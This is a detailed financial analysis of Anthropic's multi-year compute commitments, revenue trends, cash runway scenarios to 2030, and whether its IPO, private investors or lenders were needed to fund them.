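The heaviest payments come between late 2027 and the end of 2030, when the average bill is about two-thirds higher than in the first year. They come later because Anthropic orders computing capacity before it can use it, usually 12 to 18 months ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026). Much of what it ordered in the summer and autumn of 2026 should therefore arrive between the middle of 2027 and early 2028, when Anthropic starts paying for most of it.

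Payments probably also rise within that period. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites the filing's table of commitments, which lists payments of $5.2 billion for the last quarter of 2026, $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028. The table excludes leases that have not begun and agreements signed after September. Analysts often divide each supplier's minimum evenly over its contract, which overstates early payments and understates later ones.

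The low average after 2030 doesn't include the cost of chips that Anthropic hasn't yet ordered. It will need them because the five-year chip leases that begin in 2026 and 2027 will have ended or be close to ending by then. The amounts due through 2045 come mainly from the 20-year contracts for buildings and power, some of which include annual price increases, according to Global Data Center Hub.

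### What Anthropic can get out of

The minimum payments in Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $276.2 billion, or about 31 percent of the $895.4 billion total, according to Sean. Anthropic can end one of these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. The Microsoft contract also lets Anthropic cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. A supplier can't collect the minimum without building anything.

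The Broadcom equipment leases are about as firm. Neither side can cancel them unless the other defaults, according to the Reuters report. If the leases still total the $161.2 billion given in the draft, they and the cloud minimums add up to about $437 billion, just under half of Anthropic's signed commitments.

Another $213.8 billion is much less certain. Cape Fear Advisors quotes Anthropic as saying that these contracts either give it the right to terminate or depend on conditions "such as the counterparty's ability to secure financing, facilities, or regulatory approvals". Radar Digital cautions that Anthropic still can't cancel the whole amount at will. If a supplier raises the money and completes the building on time, Anthropic may well have to pay.

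Among Anthropic's suppliers, Lambda has already missed a lease deadline, and Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to raise the money it needs. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's average yearly payments to Nscale would be about 23 times Nscale's revenue, so lenders would be financing a company that depends almost entirely on one customer. In late October, Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that rely on AI data centers. Musk has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX rents out its own capacity, but Anthropic also warned investors in November that if its suppliers could not get financing, capacity might be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

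These failures would do little to reduce what Anthropic owes in the near future. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls in the twelve months after September 2026. The other $209.5 billion is about a quarter of what Anthropic expects to pay after that. If all of it fell through, Anthropic would owe far less, but it would lose capacity it was counting on and have to replace it, perhaps at a higher price.

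The rest, roughly $244 billion, presumably covers data-center buildings, power, contracts with other providers and some of the payments to SpaceX.

### SpaceX's 90-day notice

Anthropic could spend up to $120.5 billion under its SpaceX agreements, but it may have to pay far less because either side can leave on 90 days' notice. The original agreement costs $1.25 billion a month, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The later ones should bring the monthly bill to about $3.1 billion from December.

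There are now two main agreements, each with an initial period in which neither side can cancel. One period ends in January 2027 and the other in March. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would be out of one by early April and the other by the end of May, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

If Anthropic left that early, it would pay an estimated $19.5 billion from October until it was completely out, and would avoid more than $90 billion of the $120.5 billion maximum. This estimate assumes payments of about $1.7 billion a month in October and November, $3.1 billion a month from December to March, and about $1.85 billion a month in April and May. The October and November figure is the monthly average of the $5.0 billion in third-quarter revenue that SpaceX's accounts attribute to "Customer B", which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. The April and May figure assumes that Anthropic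 first leaves the original agreement, which costs $1.25 billion a month.

Anthropic seems to have made a similar calculation in its own payment schedule, probably counting only the payments it can't avoid. The 2 November amendment put the first year's bill at $69.8 billion. Cape Fear Advisors attributes about $45.8 billion to longer-term suppliers and $4.3 billion to the conditional and terminable contracts. The remaining $19.7 billion is very close to the estimated cost of leaving SpaceX at the earliest opportunity. A full year with SpaceX would cost about $34 billion. If Anthropic keeps the SpaceX capacity until September 2027, its bill for the year will be closer to $86 billion than to the published $70.7 billion.

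Anthropic has a good reason to leave its short-term contracts. It used $5.0 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter and told investors that this "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its longer contracts. It plans to replace short-term capacity as its own leased equipment comes online. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop the SpaceX agreements first.

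But Anthropic may not be able to leave SpaceX as soon as its contracts allow. It can give notice from January, but nearly all of the spending under the conditional contracts comes after September 2027. If the suppliers under those contracts are late, Anthropic will probably have to keep paying SpaceX or turn customers away. The right to cancel reduces Anthropic's risk of paying for chips it doesn't need, but SpaceX can also give notice. It could stop supplying chips that Anthropic still needs, or demand a higher price while Anthropic has no alternative.

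### How many months the new money would cover

At the published first-year rate, Anthropic's commitments cost about $5.9 billion a month. The $30 billion it raised in February, in a round led by GIC (2026) and the investment firm Coatue, would cover about five months, and the roughly $117 billion from the IPO and the private placement about twenty.

The twenty-month estimate is a little high because the bill goes up after the first year. The money would cover that year and leave about $46 billion, which would last less than five months at the average rate for the following period. In total, it would last about seventeen months, until early 2028. If Anthropic also kept the SpaceX agreements, the money would last about fourteen months.

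These figures leave out Anthropic's earlier savings and its revenue from customers, so they show how much it owes but not how long it could survive. The listing raised more than enough to cover the first year's commitments. If Anthropic went public to pay for computing power, it must have been mainly to cover the bills from late 2027 to 2030.

The comparison with February also depends on which total for commitments is used. When investors put in the $30 billion, Anthropic's latest year-end commitments were about $105 billion, so the round equaled more than a quarter of them. The $117 billion from the listing equals only about 13 percent of the November total. The listing raised almost four times as much as the February round, but Anthropic's commitments had grown more than eightfold.

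## Whether revenue can pay the bill

By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was collecting enough cash from customers to cover its running costs. But its computing contracts get much more expensive from late 2027, so revenue has to keep growing. A rough calculation suggests that revenue growth of about 19 percent a year would let Anthropic meet its signed commitments through 2030 without any money from the IPO.

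### Revenue and costs since 2025

Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile by a research firm, has the fullest set of figures from the amended prospectus. Parekh and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) add figures for the first half of both years, and Fortune (2026) has revenue for the second quarter of 2025. Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026) gives the 2025 totals, summarizing a Reuters report on the draft prospectus. Some quarterly figures below are approximate because they are the difference between the figures for two longer periods. Amounts are in billions of dollars, except for the compute cost per dollar of revenue.

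| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per $1 of revenue | Operating result | Operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | $2.51 | −2.1 for Q1 and Q2 | −1.5 for Q1 and Q2 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | $1.77 | In the Q1 row | In the Q1 row |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | $1.48 | −6.0 for Q3 and Q4 | −0.5 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | 2.95 | $1.45 | In the Q3 row | Not found |
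| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | $0.72 | −1.67 | +3.9 for Q1 and Q2 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 5.55 | $0.48 | +0.97 | In the Q1 row |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | $0.58 | −0.57 | +2.7 |

The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest and changes in the value of financial contracts. Operating cash flow is the cash the business took in minus the cash it paid out.

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.3 billion on compute, about twice its revenue of $1.2 billion. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.9 billion, or 55 percent of its $16.3 billion revenue. Revenue had grown fourteenfold, while compute costs had grown less than fourfold. As more customers arrived, Anthropic earned more from machines it was already paying for. Zinner cites the company's explanation that it had committed to the capacity in advance and revenue then grew faster than the cost.

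The improvement was faster than Anthropic expected. In May it told investors to expect an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter, with compute costing 56 cents per dollar of revenue, according to Quartz (2026). The actual profit was $974 million, with compute costing 48 cents per dollar.

This kind of improvement stops when the machines are running at capacity. Anthropic's compute costs rose by about 32 cents for each extra dollar of revenue between the first and second quarters of 2026, and by about 80 cents between the second and third.

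### Why the third quarter slipped

Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, but its operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). In the amended prospectus, which Rijo quotes, the company blamed the resulting loss mainly on $5.0 billion of short-term compute and $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations. (Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, gives the operating loss as $536 million, but the loss for the nine months minus the loss for the first half comes to $567 million, the figure in most other accounts.)

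Anthropic spent a total of $5.0 billion on short-term compute, about half of its compute spending in the quarter. SpaceX's revenue from Anthropic in the same three months was also $5.0 billion, so most of the short-term compute probably came from SpaceX.

Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much more it paid for short-term capacity than it would have paid under a long contract. The difference would be about $1.7 billion if the short-term capacity cost 50% more, and $2.5 billion if it cost twice as much.

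Either amount would make a large difference to profitability. Anthropic's published adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and stock donations, fell from 19 percent of revenue to 15 percent. Without the extra cost, it would have been between 25 and 30 percent.

Anthropic's margins may well get worse before they improve. From December the SpaceX bill should be about $9.3 billion a quarter, and Anthropic can't leave either of the main agreements before April 2027. Quarterly revenue would have to rise by more than $4 billion to cover the increase.

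The donation charges matter much less for paying bills, because Anthropic matches its employees' gifts with stock rather than cash. Without those charges, it would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. More charges are likely if employees keep donating, and the matching stock dilutes existing shareholders.

This also helps explain how Anthropic could report an operating loss of $1.3 billion for the first nine months of 2026 while its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash. Without pay in shares and donated stock, the loss would be a profit of about $4.1 billion. Anthropic also earned $1.1 billion of interest in the first half alone. The rest of the cash probably comes from third-quarter interest and from timing, such as customers paying before Anthropic pays its suppliers.

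Operating cash flow will be a less reliable guide once the large equipment leases begin. Under US accounting rules, a company that leases equipment for most of its useful life usually counts much of the rent as debt repayment, which operating cash flow excludes. Anthropic could then report healthy operating cash flow while its bank balance fell.

### Slower growth and lower prices

Revenue grew 144 percent between the first and second quarters and 47 percent between the second and third. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's models had done poorly for a while compared with its rivals' and that growth would probably pick up again in the fourth quarter. Price cuts explain only a small part of the slowdown. Nolan quotes Anthropic's estimate that cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without those reductions, growth would have been about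 52 percent.

Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900 percent, according to Sacra. Sacra also estimates that annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. As recently as December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported $70 billion as a figure that Anthropic had told investors it might reach in the future.

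Some of this revenue is insecure. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026, and most customers can leave at short notice. Anthropic also estimated that 5 to 7 percent came from customers breaking its usage policy or commercial terms. If it fully enforced its rules, it could lose $3 billion to $5 billion a year at the third quarter's rate.

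Not all of Anthropic's revenue is available to pay for compute. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic records sales through cloud marketplaces gross, meaning it counts the full price a customer pays for Claude as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a cost.

### Training and inference

Anthropic reports compute and infrastructure as one expense covering both training and inference. Sacra warns that this makes it impossible to calculate Anthropic's gross margin, what it keeps from each sale after the cost of serving the customer.

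Epoch AI has tried to separate research compute from the rest for 2025, using The Information's reports of Anthropic's projections. Those projections, made in December 2025, implied spending of about $9.7 billion for the year. Anthropic's actual operating expenses were $12.65 billion. Although the projections left out some costs, such as depreciation, the gap is large enough to make any split based on them uncertain.

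A lab that runs short of money can postpone training, but it can't stop inference without losing the revenue it brings in. If Anthropic divided its compute evenly between the two, as in the simplified example Dario Amodei gave Patel, serving customers would have cost about 29 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter. The existing models would then be very profitable, and most of the financial strain would come from building the next ones. But cutting back on training wouldn't reduce the bill much, because Anthropic would still owe its suppliers the minimum payments it agreed to.

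### Why the first-half loss was $80.7 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was about five times its revenue, but very little of the loss was money spent. EconoTimes attributes $72.4 billion of it to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar contracts.

A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that converts into 10 million shares, worth $100 each at the time of the loan. If the shares rise to $400, the note is worth $4 billion. A company that carries the note at its current value has to record a $3 billion loss, because its debt to the investor has grown by that much. But it owes the investor shares, so no cash leaves the company. When the note converts, the liability disappears from the balance sheet.

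Anthropic's notes gained value in this way because the company became more valuable. Investors valued it at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May, and this increase made its reported loss larger.

Parekh found another $8.8 billion of losses from revaluing agreements to issue notes, which brings the total revaluation losses to $81.2 billion, slightly more than the whole net loss. The remaining items are an operating loss of $0.7 billion and the $1.1 billion of interest that Anthropic earned, so without the revaluations it would have made a profit of around $0.4 billion. The Information, which Parekh cites, calculated a loss of about $8.4 billion for the same period because it excluded the other $72.4 billion of revaluation losses but not the $8.8 billion.

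Revaluations again made up most of the net loss in the third quarter, accounting for $21.9 billion of $23.3 billion. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts the nine-month loss at $104 billion, including $94 billion from the main accounting adjustment.

These losses are nearly irrelevant to whether Anthropic can pay for its data centers. They reflect a cost to the other shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company because the noteholders get shares at an old, low price. Mowshowitz considered the notes already converted for practical purposes. The main exception is Amazon's $6.2 billion of older loans, which Anthropic may have to repay in cash.

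### The first year's bill

At the end of September, Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments. The total, $131.9 billion, was almost the same as in June. Nolan's figure of $146.6 billion for "liquidity" also includes an unused credit line, and Anthropic would have to repay anything it borrowed from it.

*Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies other than banks with larger cash reserves than Anthropic in June. Most of Anthropic's money had come from investors. It had $20.3 billion at the end of 2025, then raised $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026.

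In the year starting October 2026, Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion under its signed contracts. Even if customers paid nothing, the savings it had before the IPO would cover that and leave $61 billion.

Revenue from customers would cover much of the first year's bill. If revenue stayed at the third quarter's level, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion over the year. In that quarter, it spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute and had an adjusted profit of 15 cents, so everything else cost about 27 cents. At that rate, 73 cents of each dollar would be available for compute, or about $50 billion a year. Anthropic would have to take only $21 billion from savings, or about $36 billion if it kept the SpaceX capacity until September 2027. It didn't need the IPO to pay the first year's bill.

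### Three growth paths to 2030

The later bill is harder to pay. EconoTimes puts the total due before the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion, including the first year. Whether Anthropic can pay depends mainly on how fast revenue grows, and a simple model can test this with four assumptions:

- Revenue starts from the third quarter's $17.0 billion and grows at a steady rate through the 17 quarters to the end of 2030.
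- Costs other than compute stay at 27 cents per dollar of revenue. These include salaries and, presumably, the cloud companies' share of marketplace sales, but leave out pay in shares and donated stock.
- Compute costs exactly what Anthropic has signed for: $70.7 billion in the first year and $380.9 billion from October 2027 to December 2030, spread evenly within each period. The compute expense in Anthropic's accounts doesn't appear separately, because much of it comes from the same contracts and would count twice.
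- Anthropic starts with $131.9 billion. It earns no interest, pays no tax and raises no new money.

| | 10% growth a year | 25% growth a year | 50% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2030 | $98 billion | $161 billion | $328 billion |
| Total revenue, October 2026 to December 2030 | $360 billion | $494 billion | $810 billion |
| Left for compute after other costs | $263 billion | $361 billion | $591 billion |
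| Signed compute bill | $452 billion | $452 billion | $452 billion |
| Savings before the IPO | $132 billion | $132 billion | $132 billion |
| Cash at the end of 2030 | $57 billion short | $41 billion left | $271 billion left |

At 10 percent growth, savings run out in the last quarter of 2029. At 25 percent, they fall to about $38 billion in mid-2030 and then begin to recover. At 50 percent, they never go below about $105 billion.

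Anthropic would need outside money if its revenue grew by less than about 19 percent a year, a rate between the first two paths. After using all its savings, it would still need revenue to cover about $320 billion of the $452 billion. Only 73 cents of each dollar of revenue is available for compute, so that would take about $438 billion of revenue over the 17 quarters. Revenue would total only $288 billion if it stayed at the third quarter's level. Growth of about 19 percent a year would raise the total to about $438 billion, and annual revenue would reach about $134 billion by 2030, roughly twice the third quarter's annualized revenue.

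Even at 19 percent, Anthropic would end 2030 with no savings and would still need to replace the chips whose leases were ending. To pay the whole bill from revenue and keep its savings, it would need revenue to grow about 36 percent a year, reaching about $224 billion in 2030. That fits Williams's conclusion that Anthropic needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup its spending.

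Growth of 19 percent a year is modest compared with the 47 percent Anthropic grew in a single quarter, but its growth has slowed sharply. If the quarterly growth rate halved every quarter from now on, to about 23 percent (close to Sacra's estimate for July to October), then 12, then 6, revenue would level off at about $105 billion a year in 2028. By the end of 2030, Anthropic would have used up its savings and be about $3 billion short. Three or four more quarters of fast growth followed by a plateau would therefore be almost enough, though a plateau at that level would disappoint most people who bought the shares.

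The required growth also depends on other costs. In the second quarter these were about 33 cents per dollar of revenue, and at that level the required growth rises from 19 to 23 percent.

The compute bill could shrink if suppliers with conditional contracts fail to deliver, but it could also grow a great deal. Keeping the SpaceX capacity until September 2027 would add about $15 billion, and the extra Google-designed chips that Anthropic expects to buy would add at least $125 billion. If Anthropic paid for all those chips between 2028 and 2030, it would need to grow almost 40 percent a year to manage without outside money.

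Growth as fast as the 50 percent path would almost certainly require more compute than Anthropic has signed for. The signed contracts would cost only about 36 cents per dollar of revenue in 2030, well below the 48 cents in its best quarter. But Anthropic wouldn't necessarily need new investors to pay for more. Even in the third quarter, with half of its compute at short-term prices, it kept 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on its adjusted measure. Revenue growth can cover the extra compute as long as Anthropic pays for capacity when it arrives and customers are ready to use it.

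Anthropic risks ordering computing power for fast growth and then growing slowly, and the money from the listing makes the most difference in that case. The IPO and the private placement raised its cash to almost $250 billion before fees. Phillips's lower figure of around $200 billion probably leaves out the private placement and the underwriters' option. The table compares the growth Anthropic would need with and without the new money.

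| Cash available | Growth needed for the signed bill | Growth needed for the larger bill |
|---|---|---|
| $132 billion, before the IPO | 19% a year | Almost 40% a year |
| Almost $250 billion, after the IPO | About zero | 22% a year |

With the new money, Anthropic could pay for everything it has signed for through 2030 even if its revenue never grew again, although it would have almost nothing left. It didn't need a listing to survive if revenue grew as it and its investors expected. The listing protected it in case revenue fell far short, and let it order still more compute before knowing whether customers would want it.

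## Whether private investors could have supplied the money

Private investors agreed to put $108 billion into Anthropic in the nine months before it filed to go public. If they had been willing to continue at that pace, the company could have built up its protection against slow growth without an IPO.

### Three rounds in nine months

A private company usually raises money in rounds. One or more lead investors negotiate a price with the company, and other investors buy on the same terms. That price implies a post-money valuation, which is the value of the whole company including the new money.

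| Announced | Amount | Post-money valuation | Part of the company sold | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% | ICONIQ, with Fidelity and Lightspeed as co-leads |
| 12 February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% | GIC and Coatue |
| 28 May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia |

Compute was one of several stated purposes each time. Anthropic (2025) said the September money would expand its capacity to serve businesses, deepen its safety research and support its growth abroad. In February it named infrastructure, research and products, and in May compute, safety research and products. It never said how much money would go to each purpose.

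Some of the money raised in February and May had been promised earlier. The May total included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already pledged, $5 billion of it from Amazon (Anthropic, 2026). The other $50 billion was new. The February round included "a portion" of earlier pledges from Microsoft and Nvidia, but Anthropic (2026) did not give the amount. Those pledges came to at most $15 billion, so at least half of the February round was new. Anthropic can spend money from earlier pledges just as it can spend new money, but those pledges are not evidence that investors wanted to put in more.

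Anthropic sold 7 to 8 percent of itself in each round, and a similar share in the November listing and private placement combined. The rounds grew because investors kept raising their valuation of the company, and Anthropic never had to sell them a larger stake.

### The argument in March

When reports of an IPO became more definite in March, there was good reason to doubt that private rounds could keep up with the cost of compute. February's round was the second largest in history, according to The Stack's *Anthropic raises $30bn at $380bn valuation*, behind the $40 billion OpenAI had raised a year earlier. Yet Anthropic's commitments at the end of 2025 were already about three and a half times the size of the February round. The Decision Magazine argued that AI companies resemble infrastructure projects, and that the private markets that funded earlier technology companies were not designed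 for them.

Others were more careful. In early April, Axios' *Why Anthropic and OpenAI want to go public* (2026) described private money as "deep, but it's not bottomless". It added that neither company needed to list immediately, since both had plenty of cash and could get more, particularly from Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds. *Mega IPOs Could Threaten 2026 IPO Class* (Stanford, 2026), a PitchBook note from the week before those reports, found that private markets had "not lacked capital" for Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX. Stanford was more worried about how the latest investors would get their money out.

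Doubts that private investors could supply such large sums did not last long. OpenAI closed a private round of $122 billion in the first quarter, according to GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1*, slightly more than the $117.6 billion Anthropic received in November from its public offering and private placement combined. In May, 15 weeks after its February round, Anthropic raised more than twice as much as it had in February, at two and a half times the valuation. Even excluding money pledged earlier, the May round was two-thirds larger than the entire February round.

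OpenAI's round is a less straightforward precedent than its size suggests. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised $110 billion of it, and Amazon made part of its share conditional. Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing power or chips to OpenAI, so they had reasons to invest that a pension fund would not have. At the $852 billion valuation that PitchBook (2026) recorded, the new investors received about a seventh of OpenAI, roughly twice the share that Anthropic sold in any of its rounds.

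Each of Anthropic's rounds was a little more than twice the size of the one before. A fourth round that followed this pattern would have raised over $140 billion, more than the listing did. But a fifth would have needed to raise more than $300 billion, and total US venture capital investment has never reached that amount in a quarter.

### How much private money there is

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in return for shares. In the first quarter of 2026, US companies raised $267.2 billion this way, more than double the previous quarterly record. GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* notes that only two full years, 2021 and 2025, had higher totals. But the five largest deals accounted for 73 percent of the money, and OpenAI and Anthropic together raised 57 percent.

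US venture investment totaled $412.7 billion in the first half of the year, according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026), and AI companies received 86 percent of it. If PitchBook counted the May round in full, Anthropic received 23 percent of the total. To raise its $117.6 billion privately in the second half, it would have needed about 28 percent of US venture investment, assuming the total matched the first half's. That is a large share for one company, but not much larger than its share in the first half.

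Companies going public had raised $227.5 billion in 2026 by the middle of July, according to Bloomberg data in Quartz (2026). Private investors had put almost twice that into US startups by the end of June. The stock market's advantage is that its investors already hold tens of trillions of dollars in shares, and can sell a small part of them on any trading day to buy shares in a new company.

Venture funds can't easily supply the money. They depend on pension funds, endowments and other institutions, which expect to be repaid when the companies the funds back are sold or listed. Since 2022 these institutions have paid in $169 billion more than they have received, according to PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook*, and many now hesitate to commit more. The money that venture funds have yet to invest is also concentrated in large funds. Funds of at least $500 million hold 58.7 percent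 of it, up from 39.9 percent a decade earlier (PitchBook, 2025).

### Who can buy unlisted shares

Anthropic kept going back to the same investors. Its May announcement named 27 investment firms, 22 of which it had also named in September or February. All four of the May leads had invested in February, and GIC, which co-led the May round, had invested in both earlier rounds. Repeat investment is a sign of confidence, but a company that needs ever larger rounds also has to find new investors. Few institutions can invest billions of dollars in one company, and most of those that wanted to had probably done so by May.

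Mutual funds, including many run by Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, also face a legal limit. Because their investors can withdraw money on any business day, SEC rules bar a US mutual fund from buying hard-to-sell assets if the purchase would take such holdings above 15 percent of the fund. A rise in the value of an existing investment can use up this allowance. If a fund held 6 percent of its assets in Anthropic shares after the February round, the rise in the share price alone would have taken that to about 13 percent by the end of May, assuming the rest of the fund had not changed in value. The fund could then have bought very few additional shares.

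Investors in private companies also have few ways to sell. Anthropic has arranged sales for its employees, and Stanford noted that such sales had already let employees and early backers of all three companies cash out billions of dollars. Such sales are less useful to the latest investors. Someone who bought at a valuation of $965 billion can profit only if someone else will pay more, and a private buyer at that higher price would face the same problem later. Stanford concluded that "there is eventually a ceiling to illiquid investments", but did not claim to know where it was.

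The May round doesn't fully show that private investors would have supplied the money without an IPO, because many of them must have expected to own listed shares before long. The press had been reporting on a possible IPO since December, and Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus four days after announcing the round. In June, PitchBook put the chance of an Anthropic IPO within a year at about 77 percent. The investors might have paid less per share, or invested less in total, if Anthropic had told them it would stay private until 2030. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's round, since its investors also had reason to expect a listing.

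Anthropic could probably still have raised something like November's amount privately at least once, though doing it again a year later would have been much harder. In June PitchBook estimated that the company was worth about $1,014 billion. At that value, $117.6 billion would have bought around 10 percent of it, a smaller share than OpenAI had sold. In November, according to Anthropic's announcement at the closing, seven chip and cloud companies were willing to buy $26.0 billion of unlisted stock. The other $91.6 billion, compared with $50 billion of new commitments in May, would have had to come largely from firms that had already invested.

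### Selling shares again

A private company has to negotiate the terms of each funding round. Investors can ask for special rights, such as getting their money back before other shareholders if someone buys the company cheaply. The company can't be sure of the price, or even of a deal, until the lead investors agree. This was hardly a problem for Anthropic in 2026, when investors were competing to get in, but its bargaining position would have been weaker after a few bad quarters.

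A listed company can use its public market price as the starting point for pricing new shares. Once Anthropic has filed its reports on time for about a year, it can normally register shares in advance and then sell some whenever conditions suit, without preparing another full prospectus. In June, Alphabet added almost $5 billion to its share sale in just two days. Anthropic can't do quite the same yet. It doesn't have a year of reports, and underwriters usually make a newly listed company promise not to issue more stock for a while, often 180 days.

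Index funds make it easier for a public company to sell more shares later. When the company issues new shares, its weight in the index normally rises, and the funds have to buy some of the extra stock to match, whatever their managers think of the company's spending on compute. The company receives no money when the funds buy its shares from other investors.

Individual investors can also supply a large amount. SpaceX set aside 30 percent of its IPO for them, according to SoftwareSeni, a software company's blog. That would be about $22 billion of the $75 billion it first raised, equal to three-quarters of Anthropic's February round. Axios noted in April that AI companies could reach individual investors without a listing. Still, buying a share through an ordinary brokerage account is far simpler than qualifying for a private fund.

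Anthropic might still be unable to raise money when it most needs it. If its revenue grew only 10 percent a year and it had no IPO money, it would be $57 billion short by the end of 2030. Private investors committed nearly that much in May, but revenue was then growing extraordinarily fast. After three years of slow growth, stock market investors would probably be as reluctant as private ones. Anthropic's best protection was to raise the money early, and both kinds of investor were offering it in 2026.

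### Borrowing at a lower rate

A listing can also help a company sell bonds, because investors can check its accounts and see how much shareholders' money backs the debt. The interest rate it pays then depends largely on its credit rating. S&P and Fitch call ratings of BBB− or higher investment grade, and ratings of BB+ or lower speculative, or "junk". Many insurers and pension funds must keep mainly to investment-grade debt. The market for investment-grade corporate bonds is worth about $8.6 trillion, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026).

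Anthropic's bankers wanted access to that market, and in September they were pressing the rating agencies for a quick investment-grade rating, according to Semafor's *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026). A smaller agency, KBRA, had already rated the company BB+, one step below investment grade, in June, before a large chip financing. KBRA had limited information, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (2026), a Chinese article based on documents obtained by the Financial Times. Anthropic gave the agency its revenue, adjusted operating income and a forecast for the next quarter, but not its free cash flow, the cash left after investment. KBRA's analysts had to estimate the missing figures and used a risk score instead of a full financial model.

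Borrowing privately was expensive. In the June financing, investors accepted about 8.5 percent interest on the part of the debt that depended most directly on Anthropic's payments. In October, *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* (Chang, 2026) reported that the investment firm Blackstone would earn over 10 percent for helping to finance another large set of chips. If a better credit rating let Anthropic borrow $50 billion at 6 percent instead of 10, it would save $2 billion a year in interest.

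So far the listing has not produced an investment-grade rating. Blackstone had told investors to expect one by the end of 2026, but lowered its forecast to the BB range or better after guidance from the main rating agencies, according to CFi.CN's *黑石* (2026), a Chinese summary of another Financial Times report. In late November, managers of large bond funds expected a BB rating even after the IPO, according to Radar Digital's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. One of them, Craig Manchuck of Osterweis Capital Management, wondered how to price a company that had committed to spend $900 billion in two years, though the payments actually run until 2045. Bond investors evidently still need time to understand the company, and published accounts should help.

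Anthropic has a credit line, which lets it borrow and repay money repeatedly up to a limit. In August it was about to arrange one of more than $10 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). About $14.7 billion appeared to be unused at the end of September, based on the difference between the company's stated liquidity and its cash and short-term investments. Some of the lenders' guarantees and restrictions can end if two of the three main credit-rating agencies (Moody's, S&P and Fitch) rate Anthropic investment grade.

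None of the three had published a rating by 23 November. Anthropic does not appear to have issued bonds or sold more shares between the closing of the IPO and early December. It had almost $250 billion in hand, so it did not urgently need to raise more.

### What being public costs

Private investors had seen Anthropic's figures in confidence. Now its suppliers, customers and rivals can read them too. SpaceX, for instance, can read that Anthropic plans to replace its expensive short-term capacity when its own equipment arrives, and can work out how long Anthropic will have to accept a high price. Large customers can look at Anthropic's margins before they ask for a discount.

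Quarterly results also put pressure on a listed company. While Anthropic was private, its valuation changed mainly when it raised money, and it chose to do that when business was going well. Its listed shares fell below the offer price within three trading days. The company can ignore such a fall while it has cash, but a poor quarter just before a planned share sale would make raising money more expensive. Shareholders may then push it to cut spending on training, which pays off later, if at all.

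Public investors don't always pay more than private ones, either. Of the 17 private companies worth at least $1 billion that went public in 2025, 14 did so below an earlier valuation, according to Stanford. In June, PitchBook's Harrison Rolfes called Anthropic the best AI company approaching the stock market, but described its quality as "confirmed" and its price as "pending". Anthropic risked public investors finding $965 billion too high once they had read the prospectus, but they paid about 55 percent more.

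The listing also exposes the company to lawsuits. Under US securities law, people who bought shares in an IPO can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. They can claim roughly the difference between what they paid and what the shares are worth when they sue. With 1.127 billion shares in the public offering, a fall to $10 below the offer price could lead to claims of up to about $11 billion. Any large fall will give lawyers a reason to search the 335-page prospectus for errors. The buyers would still have to find a serious one, and the company could reduce the damages by showing that something else had caused the fall.

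## Whether suppliers and lenders could have supplied the money

Unlike a pension fund, Anthropic's suppliers earn more when it buys more computing power, which gives them an extra reason to finance it. Outside lenders have joined them, and by late October 2026 had committed about $113 billion to buildings and chips for Anthropic: $15.2 billion for the five Fluidstack sites, $34.5 billion for a first set of Google-designed chips and $63 billion for the next set. That is nearly as much as the $117.6 billion Anthropic received from its listing and the private placement.

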